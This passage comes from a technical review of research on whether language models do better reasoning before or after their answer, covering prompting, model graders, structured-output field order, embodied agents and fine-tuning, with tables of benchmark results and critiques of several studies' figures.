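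Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then put the same four-part instruction into the prompt of a real product, an interview-coaching app. This prompt had more than 60 lines. It told the model to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. Jo used Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its thinking mode off:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Short prompt with the four-part instruction | 20 of 20, then 100 of 100 in a repeat |
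| App prompt, first user profile | 0 of 20 |
| App prompt, second user profile | 6 of 20 |

Jo concluded that the app's prompt led the model to commit to an answer before reasoning. In one reply from a separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, then went through the four parts, noted that the car had to be there and finally told the user to drive.

The main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the order, because the two prompts also differ in length, role and many other instructions. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, though some should have if the model had reasoned well but too late. The results for the second profile fit Jo's explanation better, since seven replies mentioned the requirement and only two of those counted as correct. The study covers one question and one model, and Jo scored the replies by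 matching phrases.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) comes closer to testing the immediate answer by itself. It adds "Final:" right after the question and compares the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Six of seven models gave "walk" the higher probability for all six phrasings of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance raised the probability of "drive" relative to "walk" in every model.

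That result suggests that the short distance leads the models to the wrong answer, and *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) explains the failure the same way. The question needs very few steps, so a shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. Reasoning first may instead help by getting the model to write down the user's goal. The need for the car is then more likely to be in the text when the model chooses between walking and driving.

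### Where reasoning first helps little or hurts

In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. According to Kurtulush's summary, reasoning before the answer helped mainly with math and symbolic problems. On MMLU, 95% of the gain came from items in which the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

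Kurtulush's own results are similar. Reasoning before the answer raised accuracy by 0 to 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where many questions ask for a single fact. A model can usually retrieve a fact it learned in training in one pass, and writing more text won't supply a fact it never learned. Models answering directly already scored between 82% and 95% on ARC-Challenge, which also left little room to improve. Some of that accuracy may come from test questions in the models' training data.

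On HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, reasoning first appeared to lower Qwen2.5-7B's score from 74.4% to 45.7% and raise Qwen2.5-32B's from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush has no explanation for the drop. The direct replies could be up to 256 tokens long, so the test compared writing code immediately with explaining it first. The figures are also inconsistent, because Kurtulush's breakdown of the tasks by difficulty implies that Qwen2.5-32B solved only about 16% of them directly, not 62.2%. The GSM8K and MATH figures pass the same check.

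Reasoning before the answer adds little accuracy on easy questions. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the largest GPT-3 model solved 90.9% of one-step math problems when it answered directly and 88.8% when it reasoned first. On problems with several steps, reasoning first raised its accuracy from 33.8% to 91.7%. Its accuracy on a set of commonsense questions fell from 79.5% to 73.5%, although Google's largest PaLM model improved slightly on the same set.

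Written steps also add chances for error, since later tokens build on a mistake as readily as on a correct result. In one of Wei and colleagues' problems, three rose bushes have 25 roses each, and each rose has eight thorns. LaMDA set up the right calculation, 3 × 25 × 8, but computed it as 300 instead of 600 and gave that as its answer.

Wei and colleagues examined 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. In 8% the only error was in the arithmetic, in 16% the model had put a wrong number into an equation, and in 22% it had left out one step. The other 54% needed substantial changes. When a calculator corrected the arithmetic and the corrected results were used in later steps, accuracy on MAWPS rose from 57.9% to 69.3%. These errors show how reasoning fails, but the model might have got the same problems wrong without reasoning first.

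If each reasoning step is correct with probability p, and the model never catches a mistake, a chain of n steps is entirely correct with probability pⁿ. When p is 98%, this probability is 90% for five steps, 67% for 20 and 36% for 50. Under these assumptions, a 20-step chain would be a poor choice for a question the model answers correctly 90% of the time without one. The formula underestimates the accuracy of reasoning models that check their work and fix mistakes.

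More reasoning can also stop improving accuracy in newer models, as it did in the simulated medical consultations that Wang and colleagues ran with Qwen3.

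## Answering first and explaining afterwards without retraining

Asking an assistant to explain its answer afterwards can change the answer, even though the explanation itself comes too late to affect it, because the network reads the instruction before answering. Adding the words "and justify your answer" (d) to a question x changes the probability of an answer y from p(y | x) to p(y | x, d). In most experiments this improves the answer slightly, but far less than reasoning first does on math problems.

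### How a promised explanation could affect the answer

The network might start preparing the explanation while it is still computing the answer. If some of this preparation also helps produce the answer, asking for an explanation could improve the answer.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested whether transformers prepare for later tokens. One possibility, which they call pre-caching, is that the network computes something useless for the current token but useful for a later one. The alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, is that whatever helps with the current token happens to help later too.

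To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Normally, an error at a late token also adjusts the computations at the earlier positions that fed into it. They blocked those adjustments, so that each position was trained only to make its own prediction. Training then no longer rewards pre-caching, and the resulting loss of accuracy shows how much ordinary training relies on it.

The first test used a made-up task in which preparing early helps. The network reads a series of random numbers, and at some positions it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A small network can't easily compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and add them up later. When the network had to output the sum at 30% of positions, the error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with the blocked version. Always guessing zero would have given an error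 of 1.26.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. GPT-2, an early model with 124 million parameters, had a prediction loss (lower is better) of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with the blocked version. A network that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. The gap between ordinary and blocked training grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, so today's much larger assistants may pre-cache more.

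This makes it plausible that a promised explanation affects the answer, but it may not improve it. Preparing for later tokens can take capacity away from predicting the current one. When Wu and colleagues had a second network supply the values from earlier positions, so that GPT-2 only had to predict the next token, GPT-2's loss fell slightly, from 3.28 to 3.26. They didn't test whether an instruction changes how much a model prepares for later tokens.

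A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve preparation, is that requests to justify an answer may tend to come before more careful answers in the training data, and the model may have learned the association.

### What four extra words gain

Sin and colleagues gave models three worked examples and told them to state the final answer immediately. They compared this prompt with an otherwise identical one that ends with "and justify your answer". They tested ten open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three commercial models on nine benchmarks, with thinking turned off.

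That makes 117 combinations of model and benchmark. According to the November 2026 revision of the paper, which replaces somewhat higher figures from May, the extra words raised accuracy in 99 of them (84.62%), lowered it in 16 and left it unchanged in two. The mean relative gain was 15.57%.

The relative figure makes the effect look larger than it is, because many of the starting scores were very low. On AMC 8, a math competition for middle-school students, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 7.09% to 11.57%, a relative gain of 63% but only 4.5 percentage points. These scores fit a test of 268 problems, with the model solving 31 instead of 19. On the February problems of HMMT, a harder competition, its score rose from 1.44% to 2.88%, a relative gain of 100% from six more correct answers out of 416.

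Averaged in percentage points, the gain over all 117 combinations is about 2.1. These are the averages over the 13 models for six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Direct | Answer, then justify | Models that gained / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 (high-school competition math) | 17.1% | 20.0% | 13 / 0 |
| HMMT February | 5.6% | 6.7% | 10 / 1 |
| GSM8K | 33.4% | 33.5% | 8 / 5 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 40.2% | 44.5% | 11 / 2 |
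| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 51.7% | 53.5% | 10 / 3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 59.6% | 61.4% | 11 / 2 |

A few models account for much of the improvement. Half of the total gain on GPQA comes from two Qwen3.5 models, which improved by 15.1 and 12.8 points, and Llama-3.1-8B contributes more than 40% of the gain on MMLU-Pro. The largest loss was 2 points, for Gemma-3-27B on GPQA.

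Many of the individual changes could be chance, including the 12 extra problems on AMC 8. Chance is a much less likely explanation for 99 gains against 16 losses, even though the 117 results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions and several belong to the same family. So the effect is probably real for these prompts, but a developer who tries it on one model and one task should expect to gain a couple of points at most and may see a loss.

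### Promising a summary or a confidence rating instead

Any request for more text might have the same effect. To check this, Sin and colleagues had three of the models promise something else after the answer, either a short summary or a statement of confidence with a brief explanation. The table shows average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-Small-24B:

| Benchmark | Nothing promised | Summary | Confidence | Justification |
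|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 33.71% | 32.59% | 34.53% | 35.88% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41.61% | 43.54% | 44.40% | 45.26% |
| GSM8K | 20.77% | 20.24% | 21.05% | 21.76% |

Promising a justification worked best each time, and promising a summary worked worse than promising nothing on two of the three benchmarks. Sin and colleagues conclude that the kind of text matters as well as the amount, and they cite the work on pre-caching to explain why.

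The evidence for that conclusion is weak. On GPQA, the justification prompt produced only 18 more correct answers out of 1,335 than the confidence prompt, which also asked for an explanation, so the two conditions overlap. On MMLU-Pro, a promised summary produced about half the gain of a promised justification, although summarizing requires no reasoning. The scores also fit the simpler explanation that some wordings elicit more careful answers. A more direct test would probe the network's activations for the content of the justification as it answers.

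### Compared with reasoning first

Post-reasoning competes with direct answering, and Sin and colleagues designed their main experiment around that comparison. An appendix also reports what some of the same models scored with thinking turned on. In each group of three figures below, the first is for direct answering, the second for answering and then justifying, and the third for thinking before a bare answer:

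| Model | GSM8K | AMC 10 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.9 / 49.9 / 95.0 | 27.2 / 29.0 / 72.4 | 38.2 / 43.6 / 57.5 | 54.7 / 59.9 / 78.1 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 52.6 / 53.0 / 91.3 | 21.8 / 22.9 / 80.4 | 43.8 / 44.7 / 65.1 | 54.5 / 53.3 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.7 / 47.7 / 97.4 | 28.8 / 32.4 / 93.3 | 49.9 / 62.7 / 78.0 | 66.0 / 65.9 / 87.1 |

Across all nine benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 34.8% when it answered directly, 38.6% when it justified its answer afterward, and 67.6% when it thought first. Thinking effort was set to low for the commercial models.

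On math, promising a justification after the answer recovers almost none of the gain from reasoning first, as expected from the limit on sequential steps. It does better on GPQA, where it gave Qwen3.5-27B almost half of the gain from thinking.

The appendix has no thinking scores for the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, Sin and colleagues got 11.5% with direct answers and 13.7% with a promised justification, far below the 73.6% that Kurtulush measured with reasoning first.

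Asking for a justification can also help when the model thinks first, but for a different reason. All three commercial models did better on all nine benchmarks when the prompt asked for one, by 4.3 points on average, even though they had already reasoned before answering. The instruction changed how much some of the open models thought. Qwen3-8B left its thinking block empty on 78% of AMC 8 problems and scored 23.5% when told to state the answer immediately, but it scored 91.8% when the prompt also asked for a justification. The same request lowered the larger Qwen3.5-27B's score by 1.5 to 12.3 points on each of the five competition sets.

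### Why the 2022 test found no gain

The new result contradicts the 2022 control test by Wei and colleagues less than it seems to. Both studies used GSM8K, and neither found a clear gain on it. The larger gains are on benchmarks that Wei and colleagues didn't use.

Wei and colleagues relied on worked examples alone, while Sin and colleagues gave an explicit instruction to models trained to follow instructions. An average effect of 2 points would also have been too small to distinguish from noise in the 2022 test.

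### Model graders

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another, and the grader can give its score before or after its reasons. A grader may process hundreds of thousands of texts, so the number of tokens per score matters.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had an early version of ChatGPT rate news summaries and dialogue replies, and compared its ratings with those of human raters. The table gives the correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged over the four qualities rated in each dataset:

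| Prompt | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Give the score only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Open question, no required format | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Rate, then explain | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analyze, then rate | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Models' ratings agreed with human ratings better when the model explained its rating afterwards than when it gave only a score. Chiang and Lee suspect that a model that has to explain its rating gives one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones.

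The results for the open question weaken that account. ChatGPT was asked how good the text was on a given scale, without being told to give the "score only", and it usually replied with just a number. Even so, the correlation rose by about 0.1, and for dialogue replies it was as high as with the prompt that asked for an explanation. At least part of the gain therefore comes from dropping the words "score only". Chiang and Lee found neither order clearly better and recommended asking for an explanation either before or after the score.

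Later studies don't agree on an order either. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) started with a grading prompt that put the explanation before the score. The scores agreed better with human annotations when they came first, and this order also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgment to 10. For 300,000 judgments, that is 3 million tokens instead of 45 million.

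*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared giving the verdict before and after the justification when models check factual claims. Llama-3.1-8B was correct 69.7% of the time with the verdict first and 72.5% with the justification first. The corresponding figures were 89.5% and 88.0% for Qwen3-8B, and 86.2% and 89.0% for the diffusion model LLaDA. LLaDA's verdict stopped changing within the first few steps in both orders, which suggests that this task needs little reasoning and may explain why the order made so little difference.

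*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a clearer benefit from reasoning first. The judges became less consistent on both easy and hard comparisons when the prompt forbade any explanation instead of asking for one before the verdict. The experiment doesn't show how judges would do if they explained themselves afterward.

Getting a verdict takes the least compute when the grader generates no text. It reads two responses, A and B, and a program compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token of its reply. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 graders would have begun with something other than "A" or "B" on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with under 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

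For those pairs, the forced verdict mostly matches whichever response came first. When Villuri and colleagues swapped the two responses, it flipped 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% for a verdict taken from the judge's full reply. Accuracy changed by less than a point in seven of ten conditions, so the shortcut does little harm when only the verdicts matter, but it would badly mislead anyone measuring the judge's bias toward the first response. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting how often a judge starts with its verdict.

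Even when a judge does start with a letter, its reasoning can lead it to the other one. This happened on up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge. In those cases, a program that stops after the first token records the opposite of the judge's final answer.

### Field order in structured output

Software often needs a model's reply in a fixed format such as JSON, which stores data as named fields. A model grading answers might return {"score": 3, "reason": "Repeats the question"}. The model writes from left to right, so it chooses the 3 before writing the reason. Field order doesn't matter to most programs that read JSON, so a developer can easily put the score first without realizing that the order affects the score.

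*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) measured the effect of field order by having models score dialogues. GPT-4's average score was 5.34 when the reason field came first and 3.26 when the score field came first, although the reasons were similar. The experiment was designed to compare the formats, not to match human ratings, so it doesn't show which scores were better. The gap shrank when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt. A team that reorders the fields halfway through a project could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in quality.

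A prompt can instruct a model to reason before answering but require it to output the answer first. A grading prompt in *BoRP* (2026) instructs the model to formulate a rationale and then assign a score based on it, but the required output is a single line with the score first. A model without a thinking block can't write the rationale before the score, so any deliberation before the score has to happen inside the network.

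Many servers can also enforce a format. At each step, the server rules out every token that would break it, so if the first field has to be a number, the model can't begin with reasoning even if it otherwise would have. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) uses this technique to rate how difficult documents are to read, and compares four setups:

- The model may write only a label.
- The model fills in an analysis field and then a score field.
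- A reasoning model thinks in its own separate channel and then gives the label.
- One request produces an analysis, and a second request reads the document and the analysis and gives the score.

The first setup is direct answering, and the other three put the reasoning before the score. The last one separates analysis from scoring but doubles the number of requests.

If a developer wants the score at the top of the screen, the model can write the reason first and the program can reorder the fields before displaying them. The user then has to wait for both fields before seeing the score. With a reasoning model, the order of the visible fields should matter less, because the score can already draw on the thinking block.

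### Acting first in cars and robots

Embodied agents, such as self-driving cars and robot arms, use models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), Lin, Zhou and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto compared this order, think-then-act, with decide-then-explain, in which the model chooses the action first.

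The first experiment tested whether the action depends on the written reasoning by replacing the model's reasoning with an incorrect version while keeping the image and the model the same. The model's F1 score for navigation decisions, which combines the share of its choices that are right with the share of right choices it finds, fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. The model followed the text even though the camera image still showed where to go. This result doesn't show how often the model's own reasoning is wrong.

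When a model acts first and explains afterwards, faulty reasoning can't affect the action. Lin and colleagues report that this order beat both reasoning first and not reasoning at all, in driving and in robotic manipulation. Reasoning first helped weaker base models but made little difference to stronger ones or made them worse.

To see what the decisions relied on, they replaced the camera image with a black frame and measured how much the probability of the correct action fell:

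c = log p(correct action | image, prompt) − log p(correct action | black frame, prompt)

The value of c was larger with decide-then-explain, which means that the decision depended more on the image. A written description of a traffic scene leaves out most of what the camera captures, so a model that relies heavily on its own description can lose information. In contrast, the text of an arithmetic problem already contains all the information needed to solve it.

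Lin and colleagues point out that the two versions also differ in training. The think-then-act model learned to predict actions from images and reasoning, while the decide-then-explain model learned to predict them from images and the prompt. Some or all of the advantage may therefore come from what the second model learned rather than from the order in which it writes while driving.

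## Fine-tuning on reasoning placed before or after the answer

Training on explanations can improve a model's answers even if it never writes an explanation when deployed. For small models that answer commonsense questions, putting explanations after the answer in the training examples has helped more than putting them before it. But in mathematics, models that reason first do much better, and on some visual tasks, models trained with explanations in either position have been less accurate than models trained on answers alone.

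### The training loss for each order

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written target texts by reducing a number called the loss. Each target token adds the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

With x for the question, y for a one-token answer and r₁ to rₙ for the tokens of the rationale r, the loss for one example is:

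Answer only: −log p(y | x)

Rationale first: −Σ log p(rᵢ | x, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) − log p(y | x, r)

Answer first: −log p(y | x) − Σ log p(rᵢ | x, y, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Training software usually averages the loss over all target tokens, so a one-token answer has a weight of 1/201, or about 0.5%, whether it comes before or after a 200-token rationale. The order does affect what the model can use to predict the answer, because the model sees the rationale beforehand only if the rationale comes first.

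Suppose each question has four options and the student model is still guessing, so it gives the correct one a probability of 25%. If the answer comes first, its token adds −ln 0.25 = 1.39 to the loss, and the model is trained directly to predict the answer from the question. If the rationale comes first, the model predicts the answer after a text that usually reveals it. It might then give the correct option a probability of 97%, which adds only 0.03 to the loss, about 45 times less. The answer token then teaches the student little except how to extract a conclusion from a rationale. The student has to learn the rest by imitating the reasoning, and in use its answer depends on reasoning it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

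When the answer comes first, training on the rationale can improve the answer only indirectly. To predict the rationale well, the model has to pick out the relevant facts in the question, and the internal features it uses to do this may also help it answer. A developer can then stop generation after the answer and still keep whatever the model learned from the rationales.

The way developers collect rationales also favors putting the answer first. They often give a teacher model the question and the correct answer and ask it to explain. These explanations follow the distribution p(r | x, y), which is what an answer-first student learns. A rationale-first student has to produce the same text without knowing the answer.

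### Small students and commonsense questions

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, compared reasoning placed before and after the answer on three multiple-choice datasets. CommonsenseQA has five options per question. OpenBookQA covers elementary science and has four options. QuaRel covers everyday physical comparisons, such as who can throw a baseball faster, and has two options. The teacher model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote a rationale for each training question, given the question and its correct answer. The rationales averaged about 36 tokens.

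The three students were GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. In each group of figures below, the first is the accuracy after training on answers alone, the second with the rationale before the answer, and the third with the rationale after it:

| Student | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 63.11 / 67.20 / 70.92 | 60.20 / 69.71 / 70.26 | 59.05 / 66.27 / 71.04 |
| Phi-1.5 | 67.77 / 70.83 / 72.56 | 56.81 / 63.49 / 72.49 | 76.82 / 79.99 / 81.36 |
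| Gemma-2B | 68.53 / 70.61 / 72.64 | 58.15 / 65.85 / 68.93 | 73.39 / 74.90 / 78.16 |

Rationales before the answer raised accuracy by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and rationales after it by 8.3. Accuracy was higher with the rationale after the answer in all nine comparisons, although the smallest gap, 0.55 points for GPT-2 on OpenBookQA, amounts to about three of the 500 test questions and could easily be chance.

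Wei and colleagues found almost no gain from putting the reasoning after the answer, but they changed only the prompt, not the model's parameters.

The rationale-first condition may not have consistently placed reasoning before the answer. One rationale in the paper begins "The answer is B because bodybuilders typically have more strength than nerds". A student model that learns to write this before its final label has already given its answer by the fourth word, so the reasoning that follows can't help it reach that answer. If many of the teacher's rationales open this way, the experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning before answering.

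Wadhwa and colleagues also tested whether the extra forward passes could explain the benefit of a rationale. They trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless filler tokens before the label. Accuracy rose up to about 11 filler tokens, then leveled off and eventually fell. It never matched the accuracy of GPT-2 trained on real rationales, so extra computation explains at most part of the gain. It can't explain any of the gain from rationales placed after the answer, because the model has already given its label by then.

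To see how training had changed the network, the researchers used each layer's activations to estimate which label GPT-2 would give. They included only questions that all three versions had answered correctly. In 80% of those cases, the version trained with rationales after the answer gave the correct label a probability above 60% by layer 32. The version trained with rationales before the answer reached that level around layer 39, and the answer-only version around layer 44. These layer numbers imply that the model was the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

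Training on explanations after the answer therefore seems to have helped the network settle on a label in fewer layers. This fits the idea that the network learned useful features from the explanations, although being confident at an earlier layer doesn't in itself make a model more accurate.

### What the student learns from the explanation

If students learn to reason from rationales, scrambling the words should remove most of the benefit. Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled the words of each rationale and repeated the training. They also kept only the 15 tokens with the greatest influence on the label, which they identified from the gradients of a GPT-2 model trained to reason first. As a control, they replaced the rationale with the 15 words closest in meaning to the answer. These are the averages over the nine combinations of student and dataset:

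| Added to the training examples | Before the answer | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full rationale | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled rationale | 32.7% | 72.0% |
| 15 most influential tokens | not tested | 74.2% |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | not tested | 73.8% |
| 15 words similar to the answer | not tested | 64.8% |
| Nothing | 64.9% | 64.9% |

Shuffling the words of the rationale lowered accuracy by only about a point when the rationale came after the answer. The student can't have learned step-by-step logic from scrambled text, so it must have learned something simpler. For the baseball question, the influential tokens included "strength", "throw" and "faster", which connect the question to the answer. Words that only resemble the answer didn't help, so this connection seems to be what makes a word useful.

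People were worse than the gradient method at finding those words. Wadhwa and colleagues paid annotators to mark at most 15 important words in each of about 2,000 QuaRel rationales. GPT-2 scored 67.06% after training on these words, compared with 71.26% after training on the tokens chosen by the gradient method and 59.05% after training on answers alone.

Shuffled rationales lowered accuracy far more when placed before the answer than after it, but poor reasoning explains only part of this difference. On QuaRel, the students scored between 20.5% and 45.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so they must often have failed to produce a usable label.

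In a related test, the researchers replaced random words in the rationales with a mask token. Students trained to write the rationale first learned to produce long runs of masks and often reached the length limit before giving a label. With 60% of the words masked, they did worse than students trained without rationales. Students trained to answer first still benefited from the rationales at that level, but did no better than students trained without them when even more words were masked.

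*Post-Semantic-Thinking* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also puts the rationale after the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues cite it as independent support for this order and describe its aim as reducing the rationale's influence on the answer.

All of this evidence comes from small student models that answered with a single letter. Wadhwa and colleagues used only English questions and did not try to improve the rationales, which came from a modest teacher model. A stronger teacher might write rationales worth imitating in full, and a stronger student might be able to imitate them.

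### Training only on the justification

In the experiments so far, the answer was part of the training target. Sin and colleagues removed it from the loss in a method they call post-reason tuning, which complements their "and justify your answer" prompts. The model reads the question and the correct answer, and training scores only the justification:

L = −Σ log p(rᵢ | x, y, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

Training therefore never directly corrects a wrong answer, so any improvement in the answers has to come through the parameters the model uses for both answering and explaining.

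The training set contained 3,500 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, from school algebra to olympiad questions. The researchers removed problems that overlapped with the mathematics benchmarks, along with justifications under 20 words. They trained ten open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and tested each on nine benchmarks.

The tuned models beat direct answering in 82 of the 90 combinations and beat the untuned models with the justification prompt in 66. The prompt alone added about 2.1 percentage points on average, and tuning added another 0.8. The extra gain from tuning was about 1.0 point on the mathematics benchmarks and 0.4 on the other three. The largest was 7.47 points, for Gemma-3-12B on AMC 8.

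The source of the justifications mattered on some tests. On GPQA, the science benchmark, Mistral-Small-24B scored 45.17% after training on justifications it had written itself. Training on a stronger model's justifications gave 36.40%, below the 40.22% it had reached with the prompt and no training. On the other three benchmarks in this comparison, the source changed accuracy by about a point or less. Sin and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from reasoning in its own style.

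They also compared their loss with the ordinary answer-first loss on three models and three benchmarks, repeating each training run with three random seeds:

| Model | Benchmark | Prompt, no training | Loss on answer and justification | Loss on justification only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | AMC 10 | 10.79% | 9.75% | 10.86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | GPQA | 42.92% | 40.90% | 42.87% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | MMLU-Pro | 45.57% | 44.90% | 45.70% |
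| Ministral-3-14B | AMC 10 | 15.51% | 14.51% | 16.01% |
| Ministral-3-14B | GPQA | 39.78% | 35.51% | 39.68% |
| Ministral-3-14B | MMLU-Pro | 54.57% | 51.43% | 54.91% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | AMC 10 | 33.03% | 32.01% | 33.15% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | GPQA | 49.21% | 48.09% | 49.36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU-Pro | 53.37% | 51.67% | 53.31% |

Leaving the answer out of the loss gave better results every time. But averaged over three seeds, training on the justification alone beat prompting the untrained model by only 0.1 points across these nine rows. Training on the answer as well made every score worse than no training. The new loss may therefore be better mostly because it does less harm.

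This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-2, which improved when answers were in the loss. But GPT-2 was learning a task and was tested on similar questions, while the larger models already knew how to answer and had only 3,500 problems to learn from. Training them to answer difficult problems without working through them may have taught them to guess or memorize.

Training on the mathematics problems also gave slightly higher scores than training on MMLU's mostly factual questions, by 0.5 to 0.8 points on average across the three general benchmarks. This may be because explanations of factual answers contain less that transfers to other questions.

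### A video model and 900 examples

In *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*, Singh, Challagundla and colleagues (2026) applied answer-first distillation to InternVL2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about video. From the CinePile dataset of questions about movie clips, they chose 900 for which the model's top two answers were almost equally probable. A 4-billion-parameter teacher model was given each question with its answer and wrote a rationale of at most 20 tokens.

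The untrained student scored 30.34% on CinePile. It scored 36.34% after training on answers alone and 38.34% after training with rationales placed after the answers. Replacing the rationales with unrelated text lowered accuracy to 28.00%, so the content of the added text mattered. The researchers report that putting the rationale first made the student worse and biased it toward the last option, but they give no accuracy for that version.

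They attribute the benefit of answering first to the student's limited capacity. They also found that rationales from a 26-billion-parameter teacher helped less, with a score of 37.41%. Larger teachers wrote longer explanations. On another video dataset, ActivityNet-QA, training on answers raised accuracy from 40.20% to 41.46%, and adding rationales raised it to 43.19%.

Singh and colleagues report scores so regular that separate test runs would almost never produce them. They tried three ways of choosing the 900 examples: at random, by difficulty, and by the gap between the top two answers. Without rationales, the difficulty-based set gives scores exactly halfway between those of the other two sets, apart from rounding, both overall and in all five question categories. Adding rationales to the difficulty-based set then raises the overall score and every category score by exactly 1.50 points.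 Unless the researchers can explain the pattern or another team repeats the experiment, the study adds little support for putting the rationale second.

### Reasoning as a separate training task

A rationale doesn't have to share a target text with the answer. In multi-task training, one prompt asks the model for the answer and a different prompt asks it for the rationale:

L = −log p(y | x, answer prompt) − λ · Σ log p(rᵢ | x, rationale prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

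The number λ sets the rationale's weight in training. Neither the answer nor the rationale is conditioned on the other. In use, the developer sends only the answer prompt, so the model is as fast as one trained on answers alone.

*Distilling Step-by-Step* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known for small language models. Sin and colleagues point out that, unlike post-reason tuning, it includes the answer in the training loss.

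Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aux-Think*, compared separate tasks with both orders for a simulated robot that follows written directions through a building. At every step, an 8-billion-parameter model sees the directions, the current camera image and eight earlier images, and it chooses to move, turn or stop. A larger model had written the reasoning for more than 320,000 such steps. All four versions trained on the same data:

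| Training | Reached the goal | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 35.1% | 1.25 s |
| Reasoning before the action | 11.4% | 30.62 s |
| Reasoning after the action | 29.0% | 28.97 s |
| Reasoning as a separate task | 41.3% | 1.25 s |

The reasoning text itself helped when the model learned it as a separate task, raising the success rate by 6.2 points. Adding a third task, in which the model reconstructed the directions from the camera images, raised the rate to 44.2%.

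Reasoning before the action failed badly because the training data showed only correct routes. After one wrong turn, the robot faced views it had never learned to reason about, so it described the scene incorrectly, acted on that description and moved further off course. Both versions that wrote reasoning almost never succeeded on routes that took more than 70 steps.

The 6-point loss from reasoning after the action, compared with training on actions alone, is harder to explain. The robot writes the explanation after choosing its action, and the next step starts again from the directions and the images, so the explanation can't lead it to a wrong action. The loss must come from how training or the prompt changed the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that preparing an explanation takes up capacity the model needs for choosing the action.

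Long explanations may also leave the action with little weight in the averaged loss. A developer can prevent this by training on the action and the explanation as separate tasks, because the action examples then contain only the action. However, Wang and colleagues found that reweighting the reasoning in the combined targets helped only modestly, so explanation length is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

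### When the training signal is a reward

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Think or Not Think*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2-VL models, which take images and text as input, with rewards for correct answers. One version had to think before answering, one had to answer and then explain briefly, and one could give only the answer. In each group of figures, the first is for thinking before, the second for explaining after, and the third for the answer alone:

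| Benchmark | 2-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial questions about images) | 70.36 / 73.65 / 76.76 | 80.36 / 81.61 / 80.67 |
| PuzzleVQA (visual puzzles) | 52.50 / 64.70 / 70.85 | 66.60 / 80.45 / 80.65 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA (puzzles unlike those in training) | 27.72 / 26.94 / 29.17 | 24.78 / 28.11 / 29.39 |
| MathVista (math with images) | 44.90 / 48.50 / 48.80 | 64.60 / 62.00 / 59.10 |
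| MathVision (harder math with images) | 16.45 / 14.80 / 13.49 | 21.71 / 21.71 / 18.09 |

Sin and colleagues cite this study and *Aux-Think* as cases in which answer-first tuning did worse than tuning without reasoning. In this study, that is true of six of the ten comparisons, including all four on puzzles. Answer-first tuning did better in the other four, three of which are in mathematics.

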